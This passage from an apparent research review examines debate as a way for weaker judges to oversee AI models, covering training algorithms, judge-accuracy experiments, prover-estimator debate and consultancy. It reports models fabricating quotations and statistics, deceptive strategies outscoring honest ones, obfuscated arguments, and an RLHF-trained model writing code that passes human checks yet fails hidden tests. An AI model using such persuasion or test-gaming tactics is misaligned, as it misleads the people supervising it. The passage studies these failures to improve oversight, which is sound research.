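C₀ and C₁ are the scores of the two speeches, and γ is a constant, set to 7 for debate. In the example, scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Scores of 0.61 and 0.59 would have given σ(0.14), or about 0.53, which is close to indifference. Ordinary DPO would have set the target to 1 for both pairs.

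The model's own preference between the speeches comes from how their probabilities have changed:

P_θ = σ( β [ log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. The constant β, which Arnesen and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how strongly the method ties the model to the reference. Before training, the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and P_θ is 0.5. Training changes the weights to bring P_θ closer to P. The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy

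H(P, P_θ) = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ)

which is smallest when the two are equal.

P_θ equals P when the expression in square brackets equals γ(C₀ − C₁)/β, which is 14 times the difference between the scores. For scores of 0.80 and 0.60, that is 2.8, so the odds of the model writing the better speech instead of the worse one should become e^2.8, or about 16, times what they were in the reference model. For scores of 0.61 and 0.59, the odds should rise by only about a third. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart.

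The loss has another term, and here the formula in the paper seems to contain a mistake. It reads

H(P, P_θ) + α π_θ(y_w)

where y_w is the better speech and α is 0.005. Since training reduces the loss, adding the probability of the better speech would make that speech less likely. Arnesen and colleagues describe the term as a small supervised loss that encourages the model to raise this probability. The usual supervised loss is a negative logarithm, so the formula they intended is presumably

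H(P, P_θ) − α log π_θ(y_w|x)

The term is there because the main loss depends only on how likely the two speeches are relative to each other. The model could meet the target of 16 by making the better speech half as likely and the worse one 33 times less likely, with the lost probability going to speeches nobody has judged. The term discourages this by adding a small reward for the better speech itself.

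Arnesen and colleagues trained for two rounds. After the first, they had the trained model debate itself to produce another 7,512 pairs, added these to the old ones, and retrained from the supervised model on all 15,024. In training, they updated only a set of added weights, much smaller than Llama's own, which is a common way to save memory.

In the ideal case, this kind of training multiplies the probability of each speech by a factor proportional to e^(14C). Suppose the manipulative phrase from the earlier example, which the untrained model produces once in 100,000 debates, raises the judge's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. Its probability would increase by a factor of about 270, to roughly one in 370. This assumes that the phrase turns up in the data. The two rounds together contained about 30,000 speeches by the target debaters, so if the phrase appears once in 100,000 speeches, there is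 only about a 26% chance of seeing it. These rough numbers suggest that the optimisation was fairly mild, and that judge accuracy could hold up here but still fall in a longer run.

### Policy gradients for a proposer and a critic

When one player writes a solution and the other attacks it, a simpler algorithm than PPO will do. The model plays out several debates on the same question. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each speech, A_i, and changes the weights θ in the direction

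Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x_i)

Here ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x_i) is the direction that raises the probability of speech y_i fastest. The advantage is usually the speech's reward minus the average reward of its group. The policy gradient update makes a speech more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative.

The choice of group needs care when there are two roles. Suppose the model plays four debates on a question it finds fairly easy, and the judge gives the solutions 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The two rewards in each debate add up to 1, so the critiques receive 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the average over all eight speeches is 0.5 regardless of the judge's scores.

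| Debate | Solution, compared with all speeches | Solution, compared with solutions | Critique, compared with all speeches | Critique, compared with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

If the algorithm compares each speech with the average for all speeches, it reinforces even the worst solution and discourages even the best critique. Comparing solutions with solutions and critiques with critiques fixes this. Over a very large number of debates, both methods would produce the same update, because probabilities must add up to 1 and an adjustment applied equally to every possible speech cancels out. With only a handful of debates per question, using the average for all speeches adds a lot of noise.

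Even with separate averages, if every debate has its own solution, a critic's reward depends heavily on which solution it gets. A lazy critique of an obviously wrong solution may earn 0.9, while a careful critique of a nearly correct one earns 0.3. The algorithm would then reinforce the lazy critique.

Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by sampling debates in a way they call "prefix-then-diverge". For each question, the program picks one turn at random. It plays the debate once up to that turn, then has the model write several alternative speeches for it. The debate continues separately from each alternative to the end and receives its own verdict. Only the alternatives at the chosen turn count towards the update. When that turn is the critique, all the critiques attack the same solution, so a difference in their rewards is evidence about the critiques. When it is the solution, each solution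 gets only one critique, so its reward depends partly on which critique it happens to get.

Arnesen and colleagues branched at every turn but into only two speeches, which suits a training method that needs pairs of speeches. Branching once into many speeches gives a better estimate of the average for that turn, but each debate then trains only one role. When a debate consists of a solution and a critique, about half of each batch trains the proposer. If the proposer also writes a rebuttal, its share rises to about two thirds, but only half of that share trains it to write solutions.

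Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm on these samples and do not explain how it calculates advantages. They did train all of the model's weights. Their model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, was far more capable than Llama 3 8B.

### Why two learners are harder to train than one

When a model trains alone against a frozen judge, a solution that earns 0.8 today will still earn about 0.8 after the next hundred updates. If a critic is also training, the same solution may earn 0.8 now and 0.4 later, because the critic has learned to attack it. Each player's update responds to the opponent's previous behaviour, and large updates can overshoot.

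The effect appears in a simple game where one player chooses x to make xy large and the other chooses y to make xy small. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. If both players keep taking small steps in whichever direction currently helps them, they circle the equilibrium, and each circle is wider than the last. Their distance from it grows by about 87% per circle when the step is 0.2 times the slope, but by only 17% when the step is 0.05 times the slope.

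Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of what they used without a critic. They say only that this was for stability with more than one player and don't describe what went wrong at the higher rate, so the two-number game is one possible explanation. The proposer took more steps to reach its best accuracy because the learning rate was lower and half of each batch went to the critic.

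Sharing weights between the players may also cause trouble. An update that makes critiques more aggressive also changes the weights used to write solutions, and only the prompt distinguishes the two roles. Kenton and colleagues mention that the roles may interfere with each other, and that separate weights would double the memory needed. But sharing could also help, since a model that learns to spot a missing step in somebody else's proof may leave out fewer steps in its own. Kenton and colleagues' experiments do not separate these effects, because both roles shared weights in every debate run.

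When the algorithm compares speeches within a group, neither player can learn much if one gets too far ahead. Suppose the critic wins almost every time, and the judge gives no votes to any of the eight solutions to a question. Their average reward is 0, so every advantage is 0, and the update contains no information about which solution was best. The critiques all receive the full reward, so their advantages are 0 too. This is a reason to use handicaps such as the critic's word limit, apart from any effect they have on honesty.

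### Training against past opponents

Small training updates can still produce slow cycles, which a comparison of neighbouring checkpoints can miss. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, a player who always trains against its latest version may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

Fictitious play is an old remedy from game theory in which each player looks for the best reply to the opponent's whole history of moves, not just the latest one. If that history is an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, no reply wins on average. In two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of moves, the average of each player's choices over time approaches an equilibrium strategy.

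A debate has too many possible speeches for a training program to compare them all and find the best reply. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming an oracle, a procedure that takes a mixture of opposing strategies and returns a good reply to it. The program then only has to store the replies it has found so far. For debate, the oracle could be a training run against a collection of saved checkpoints, with a different one as the opponent in each debate.

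Guarantees for such methods usually depend on each player's regret, which is the difference between what it scored and what it could have scored by using the best single strategy throughout against the same opponents. If each player's average regret per round is at most a small number δ, and both then play their averaged strategies, neither can gain more than 2δ by switching to another strategy.

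This result is only a limited guide to training language models. Reinforcement learning is an unreliable oracle because it may miss the best reply entirely. The guarantee also covers the average of all the strategies used during training, but a developer would probably want to release the last checkpoint. Finally, the equilibrium is for the game as the judge actually scores it. If the judge reliably falls for some trick, the best strategies may include it, and training against past opponents would only help the debaters find and keep it.

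In the runs by Radhakrishnan and by Kenton and colleagues, debaters trained only against the current version of the model. Arnesen and colleagues came slightly closer to fictitious play by keeping the pairs from their first round. Half of the final training data came from debates against the supervised model and half from debates against the model after one round of training. But the supervised model also wrote the speeches in the older pairs, so those pairs show only how an earlier debater did against an earlier opponent. An oracle would need to know how the current debater would do against that opponent.

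## Whether judges become more accurate as debaters are trained

Optimists about debate predict that judges will get more questions right as debaters get better at winning, whichever algorithm trains the debaters. Researchers have tested this mainly with questions from QuALITY about long stories that the debaters can read and the judge can't.

In the first experiments, the debaters were people. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave human judges a short time with each story and one or two rounds of debate about it, and the debates did not make the judges more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges completely and found that debate did make them more accurate. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael's group credited the longer debates, the judge's freedom to ask questions, and the wider gap between what the debaters and the judge knew.

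### Selecting persuasive speeches

Debating skill is much easier to adjust in language models than in people. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built 20 debaters of different strengths from four models without changing any weights. Some used best-of-N sampling. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a second model writes several criticisms of a draft speech, a scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the speech to address it. The scorer, GPT-4-Turbo, could stand in for the judge because neither could read the story.

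Khan and colleagues gave each debater an Elo rating based on four tournament matches, then had each one argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge picked the correct answer. When the researchers rated debaters separately for defending correct and incorrect answers, debaters were more persuasive defending correct ones, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters, both of which the optimistic case predicts.

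GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, was right 76% of the time when it heard the strongest debaters. Without debate, it was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% when it could also read the story, so debate closed about 60% of that gap. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it.

The upward trend is weaker evidence about training than it first appears, because the best predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it used. A better model probably also reads better and may find the decisive passage more often, whichever side it argues. Judge accuracy would then rise with Elo even if selecting for persuasiveness had no effect. Comparing versions of the same model is a more direct test. Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with persuasiveness when they looked only at best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1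 and GPT-4-Turbo, but Arnesen and colleagues consider the relationship ambiguous for debaters at GPT-4's level. GPT-4-Turbo's skill also stopped improving beyond 16 samples. This could be a real ceiling or a result of the settings, since the 32-sample version generated its speeches with more randomness.

Another complication is that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, although Khan and colleagues revised the prompts to make this rarer. Any remaining concessions don't easily explain why judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Best-of-N sampling should filter out concessions because they are unpersuasive, and this helps the debater with the wrong answer. By contrast, judges became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive.

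Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters invented more quotations. Khan and colleagues also tried showing the judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone, and much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so on average the arguments seem to have helped the debater who was wrong more. The researchers kept the arguments because debates that include them are more natural for people to read and closer to how people would use such systems.

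Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, looked for the same trend by evolving prompts. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, ranging from using logical deduction to inventing data. After each tournament, they dropped the worst half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. In one test, with a seven-billion-parameter model and ten questions, Elo ratings and judge accuracy correlated at 0.89.

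That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten questions give only a coarse measure of accuracy and one of the seven families was a control group of deliberately inept strategies. Reedi and colleagues built that family by selecting the strategies that lost. Incoherent debaters will have low ratings and give the judge little help, so this family alone could produce much of the correlation. In a longer test with 100 questions, the strategies based on reason improved fastest at first, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two of 20 generations.

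### Claude 2 and a judge that also learned

Unlike the debaters described above, Radhakrishnan's debaters at Anthropic learned from losing, and they became more convincing. On 500 questions held out from training, later checkpoints of Claude 2 had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, and best-of-N sampling raised the ratings further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the model was learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

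Radhakrishnan found no strong effect when he plotted judge accuracy against the Elo ratings of debaters in self-play. Accuracy did improve during the project, but the improvement came with training the judge. The table compares the judge with a "blind" judge that never saw a debate.

| Training step of the judge | Judge with the debate | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
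| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Each row pools debaters of every strength, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects a better judge, not better debaters. The blind judge scored well above 50%, presumably because the wording of some questions and answers gives hints. But training did not improve it on new questions, so the judge that read the debates probably did not improve merely by using such hints better, and seems to have learned something about reading debates. With 500 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points if every question counts once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

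Radhakrishnan's judges also did much worse when the debater with the wrong answer was the stronger of the two. The trained judge handled such mismatches better but was still vulnerable to them. This supports the use of self-play.

He did not treat the flat relationship between skill and accuracy as a strong reason to doubt debate, and thought it more likely reflected the limits of the models then available. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but accuracy would also have stayed flat if training had improved debaters' evidence and their tricks by similar amounts, and his results can't distinguish between these explanations.

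### A small gain with Llama 3

Arnesen and colleagues published the first training run in which judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. They tested their Llama 3 8B debaters on 433 questions, after removing questions that shared a story with the transcripts used in supervised training.

Training made the debaters better at winning. The supervised model's Elo rating implied that it would win 31% of debates against an average checkpoint, and the final model's rating implied 67%. Those win rates correspond to ratings about 262 points apart, which predicts that the final model would beat the supervised one 82% of the time. In direct matches, it won 82.5% of the time. The prediction would have been wrong if the final model had beaten the middle checkpoints but lost to the supervised model.

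Judge accuracy in self-play was 4 percentage points higher for the final model than for the supervised one, a difference of about 17 of the 433 questions, with a p-value below one in a million. One debate per question at the start and end of training could not produce so small a p-value, so the test must have used many more debates, presumably including those from intermediate checkpoints. The result is strong evidence that accuracy rose during this run, but weaker evidence that it would rise in another run or with a different set of stories. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model for debates with only one turn, and judge accuracy rose with that model's skill too.

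The gain in accuracy matters because the debaters were trained only to win, and their reward did not depend on which answer was correct. The researchers used the answer key to choose one right and one wrong answer for each question, but a debater earned the same reward for convincing the judge of either. The frozen judge had learned from human verdicts, not from the answer key. If the reward had depended on correctness, a rise in accuracy would have been unsurprising, and we could have inferred little from it about questions whose answers nobody knows.

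Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues classed a question as easy if the supervised model chose to defend the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and as hard otherwise. Across all checkpoints, the judge was right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones. So two copies of a model that would have picked the wrong answer could still lead the judge to the right one more often than not.

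That result is encouraging for a method meant to supervise models that make mistakes. It calls for some caution, because the supervised model had not been trained to answer questions and may have got some wrong that it could have answered with more thought. The judge might also have guessed some answers from their wording. But Khan's judge, another version of GPT-4-Turbo, did no better than chance on questions from the same hard subset when it saw no debate, which suggests that wording explains little of the result.

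### More evidence, little refutation

The trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the supervised model's. In the earlier formula for the judge's leaning, E + T_c − T_w, more quotation can increase E, the contribution of evidence. If the story supports the correct answer better than the wrong one, two debaters who both quote more will on average leave the judge better informed, even if neither exposes the other's mistakes.

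Judges were as accurate after one turn, when the debaters had no chance to rebut each other, as after two. When judges instead read independently written speeches for both sides, they were 75% accurate, compared with 77% for debate. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the debaters were not meaningfully refuting each other or the judge ignored it when they did.

In one published transcript, two debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling together. One says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having many children there. The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes a grandfather who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars. In their second speeches, each debater accuses the other of misreading the quotation. These rebuttals change little, because a judge who can't see the story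 has few ways to tell whose reading is right.

Khan and colleagues had found something similar in debates of up to six rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate in longer debates.

The best positive result leaves largely untested the 2018 proposal's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. What Arnesen's group observed is closer to good quotations being harder to find for a false answer than for a true one. That could be useful, but it requires a source that both debaters can quote and a program that checks the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without such checks, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

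The amount of quoted material may also help explain why the two training projects disagree. Radhakrishnan reported that it stayed about the same during training at Anthropic, while Arnesen's debaters nearly doubled theirs. Perhaps Anthropic's debater, Claude 2, already quoted about as well as it could, and Arnesen's much smaller Llama 3 8B had more to learn. This is only a guess, because the projects also differed in their training algorithm, judge, reward and choice of questions. If it is right, the gain from training should shrink once debaters have learned to find the relevant passages, and further improvement would have to come from better arguments.

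### Prover-estimator debate

Longer arguments bring the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 and which rarely arises in these short debates. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many difficult subclaims. The opponent may know that one of them must be false but be unable to find which one, so the judge never sees the flaw.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument.

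1. Alice states an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can check.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither player can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to pick out a step, and he would be right 1% of the time. In the new game, he can give every step a probability of 99%. Those probabilities are accurate given what the players know, so Alice can't gain by calling any of them too high or too low. They are also compatible with the whole argument being false, so Alice no longer wins the debate by hiding the flaw.

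Under this protocol, an honest argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true also looks doubtful if Bob gives each step a 99% probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to find a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes in the probabilities. They prove that an honest prover wins under this and some other conditions. An honest estimator also wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one with an unstable argument, and doesn't need much more computation than the prover. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a wrong definition of stability.

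A proof about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players on QuALITY questions. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and larger commercial models, acting as an oracle, decided by majority vote whether the final subclaims were true. Most of the work used two separate copies of a Llama model with only one billion weights. The estimator could read the story, unlike the judges in the experiments by Khan and Arnesen.

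The training loop ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each question in the batch. After every iteration, the estimator trained on the oracle's labels to reduce its Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. After every fifth iteration, a reinforcement learning update rewarded the prover for exposing bad probabilities and for arguments that led to correct answers. A penalty discouraged the prover from drifting far from the original model.

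Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's Brier score perhaps varied a little less than without training, but it did not steadily improve. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, which may mean very little, because if 60% of the subclaims were true, it could reach that accuracy by calling every one of them true. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a published transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the claims are true or false.

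Guan and Hou's measurements don't support their claim that the players converged on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities for its next words have moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat. The prover ended up playing badly because it had hardly changed, rather than because reinforcement learning had led it to a bad strategy.

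### Whether the models were too small

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, not just to scale. Their main evidence is that models with three and eight billion weights did no better. The estimator's score still fluctuated, and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

Arnesen and colleagues' results give the claim some support. Their Llama 3 8B model learned to win ordinary debates about the same kind of stories, so eight billion weights are enough to learn some form of debate. But their debaters had first imitated more than 2,500 speeches, while Guan and Hou started from general-purpose models with no practice in breaking claims into parts. The amount of training also differed greatly. A prover that updates every five iterations gets 20 updates in 100 iterations, while a single pass through Arnesen and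 colleagues' final 15,024 pairs, in batches of 32, made about 470.

The larger models therefore don't provide a clean test. The run with eight billion weights took four days for 120 iterations. On the same schedule, that would be only 24 updates for the prover. If a small model and a somewhat larger one both fail after so few updates with noisy rewards, the reason could be the number of updates or the noise. Guan and Hou list model size and computing power among the likely causes, and take the incoherent transcript as a sign that more advanced models are needed.

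There is also evidence that two competing players can both learn from this kind of training. In the 2026 runs by Kenton and colleagues, which used a far more capable model, the proposer and the critic both improved against fixed opponents early in training. Their game was simpler than prover-estimator debate, so the special demands of that protocol may still be a serious obstacle. Guan and Hou's plan for further work would test this better. They suggest checking the oracle's labels, then training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the prover against it.

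We also can't tell from their experiment whether judges would become more accurate. They say they computed the accuracy of the final answers on held-out questions, but they report no figures. They also don't report results for the two comparisons they describe, a model that answers directly and a debate without an estimator. The negative result suggests that this protocol is difficult to train, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

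### A judge who lacks the text

The positive evidence from trained debaters is thus a 4-point gain on one dataset. The judge in that experiment, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the Llama debaters but couldn't read the story they were debating. Khan's untuned GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the text, so the task was well within such a judge's ability. Debaters can help a judge that lacks the text by quoting it, but it is less clear how they could help one that has the full text and can't follow the reasoning.

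Debates without hidden text have given less consistent results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used code and logic problems, the benefit depended on the critic's ability. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies before less capable or less expert judges, and gave the debaters no private source to quote. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

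Model judges mostly did not improve. When the researchers left the models' prior beliefs alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. These debaters had no training in debate, so the results don't show what training would have done. They do show that a judge can hear two capable models argue without becoming more accurate, which is a harder starting point than the one Arnesen's debaters had.

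## What happens when a lone advocate is trained

Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as Arnesen's debaters learned to win. This is evidence for debate only if a model arguing alone would not have produced the same rise. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked with Arnesen on the Llama 3 experiments, described consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Arnesen and colleagues call it a worst case of RLHF, because an ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend a wrong answer.

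Arnesen's training run didn't confirm the common expectation that a consultant that gets better at persuading will make its judge less accurate. The main evidence for that expectation comes from an experiment that involved no training.

### How agreement limits accuracy

Khan and colleagues used the same methods to make consultants more persuasive as they used for debaters. The more often a consultant persuaded the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, the less accurate the judge became. When consultants picked the best of 16 speeches, the judge was right 54% of the time, compared with 76% for debate.

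Part of this decline is arithmetic. Let a be how often the judge agrees with a consultant who is right, and b how often it agrees with one who is wrong. Both cases are equally common, so

win rate = (a + b) / 2

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time and always wins, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues added this point to their data when they fitted trend lines. A consultant who wins 90% of the time must win at least 80% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy can't exceed 60%. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan's judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Michael called that judge "way too exploitable by consultancy".

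GPT-4-Turbo's readiness to agree had already pushed its accuracy close to chance. A judge less ready to agree might have learned more from the same speeches. Debate doesn't have this limit, because the judge must reject one debater however persuasive both become. The falling line for consultancy and the rising line for debate therefore partly reflect how each format handles an agreeable judge.

Arithmetic explains only part of the decline, because best-of-N sampling helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. Human judges were also less accurate with consultancy (78%) than with debate (88%). An accuracy of 78% means they agreed with consultants 56 percentage points more often when the consultant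 was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't agreeing with everything. The human results support debate's lead over consultancy, but they don't show what happens as a consultant improves, because the comparison used consultants of a single strength.

### The trained consultant

Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultant much as they trained their debaters, against the same fine-tuned judge. The consultant gave two speeches, and the judge could not ask questions.

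At first this judge sided with the supervised consultant too rarely, only 36% of the time. This may be because it was trained on consultancies by people and GPT-4-Turbo, and a small Llama model's speeches were weaker or unfamiliar. By the end of training, the consultant's win rate had risen to about half (the paper gives both 50% and 52%).

Judge accuracy showed no clear change. By the formulas above, if accuracy is constant, the difference between a and b is too, so a 14-point rise in the win rate means that both rose by 14 points. The consultant became more persuasive by the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The next table assumes that accuracy was 68%, its average over all checkpoints, at both the start and end of training.

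| | Supervised consultant | Trained consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees when the consultant is right | 54% | 68% |
| Judge agrees when the consultant is wrong | 18% | 32% |
| Judge accuracy | 68% | 68% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 25% | 32% |

On these figures, the judge would accept almost twice as many wrong answers after training. That matters to anyone who acts only on the answers a judge accepts. Someone more worried about rejecting good answers would prefer the trained consultant.

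The consultant's habits fit this pattern. After training, it used 70% fewer quotations than the supervised model, although the amount varied so much that this trend was barely significant. The judge couldn't see the story, and the consultant's second speech gave it almost no new evidence, because 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first speech. The debaters, by contrast, had learned to quote more. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to an opponent's speech with better evidence, and a consultant in training never faces that comparison.

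Some of what the consultant learned may have worked only on its own judge. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which had no special training, judge the same checkpoints. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Noise could explain part of this difference, since the consultants' win rates covered a much narrower range, which makes a correlation harder to see.

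These results don't show that training a consultant is harmless. Arnesen's run ended when the judge agreed with the consultant about half the time, which is the right overall rate for a consultant who is right half the time. Further training could have raised this win rate to 80%, and accuracy could then have been at most 70%, because the maximum possible accuracy falls as the win rate rises above 50%. The results also don't rule out a small improvement. With consultants trained to give only one speech, judge accuracy tended to rise with the consultant's skill, though not by a statistically significant amount.

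### How much the opponent contributes

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and reads their replies, and the debaters have trained against an opponent. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues tested the consultant in three formats.

Single consultancy is the ordinary kind. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a separate consultancy for each answer, and the experimenters average its two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. All three used the same consultant, which had trained only for single consultancy.

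Averaging helps because it can cancel out a judge's general suspicion or agreeableness. Suppose the judge gives a consultant a 45% chance of being right when it defends the correct answer, and 30% when it defends the wrong one. In single consultancy, the judge rejects the consultant in either case and is right half the time. But a 30% chance for the wrong answer implies 70% for the correct one. Averaging 45% and 70% gives the correct answer 57.5%, so the judge now gets the question right every time without reading anything new.

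The table gives judge accuracy over all checkpoints, using the earlier split into easy and hard questions.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points. Hearing the other side separately accounts for 4 of them, and seeing both sides together for another 3. That leaves about 2 points for everything that requires an opponent, including the replies and the different training.

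Debate's lead probably comes more from the debaters' training than from their replies to each other. In a one-turn debate, neither debater sees the other's speech, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript as in a one-turn double consultancy. But during the debaters' training, the judge compared their speeches with an opponent's. Since one turn worked as well as two in both debate and consultancy, removing the replies did not remove debate's lead. This is a rough inference from small differences. A better test would train one model for double consultancy and compare it with one trained for debate.

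The 2-point average lead may understate the effect of training, because it includes checkpoints that had hardly been trained. If accuracy had risen steadily from 75% to 79% with debate and stayed at 75% with double consultancy, the average lead would be 2 points but the final lead would be 4. This example matches the reported 4-point rise for debate and the lack of an upward trend for double consultancy, but Arnesen and colleagues don't give the accuracy of each format at the last checkpoint.

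Debate's lead over double consultancy was also uneven, at 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 points on hard ones. If an opponent helps mainly where the model would otherwise have chosen wrongly, it helps where supervision needs it most. But only about 147 of the 433 questions were hard, so 3.7 points is a difference of about five questions. It would be worth checking this result on a larger set before relying on it.

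### When people judge the trained model

All the judges in Arnesen's experiments were language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest test with people, and it examined whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. The models chose their own answers, so this was a single-player baseline rather than consultancy, and training could in principle have made the answers better as well as more persuasive.

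Wen and colleagues trained two models with PPO. One, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, answered two-choice questions from QuALITY and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used substitutes for them. For the reading questions, they tried one reward model trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded the programming model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

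People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which version they were seeing. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, though the stories average about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

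Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often and made more mistakes in judging it. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
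| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first case, people did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

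The untrained reading model also invented evidence, but it often produced nonsense or contradicted itself. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. It supported one wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and a reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tried. One passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

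Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task, which cast doubt on these results as evidence that an unopposed model learns to mislead people. The program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, classified about 87% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the story text.

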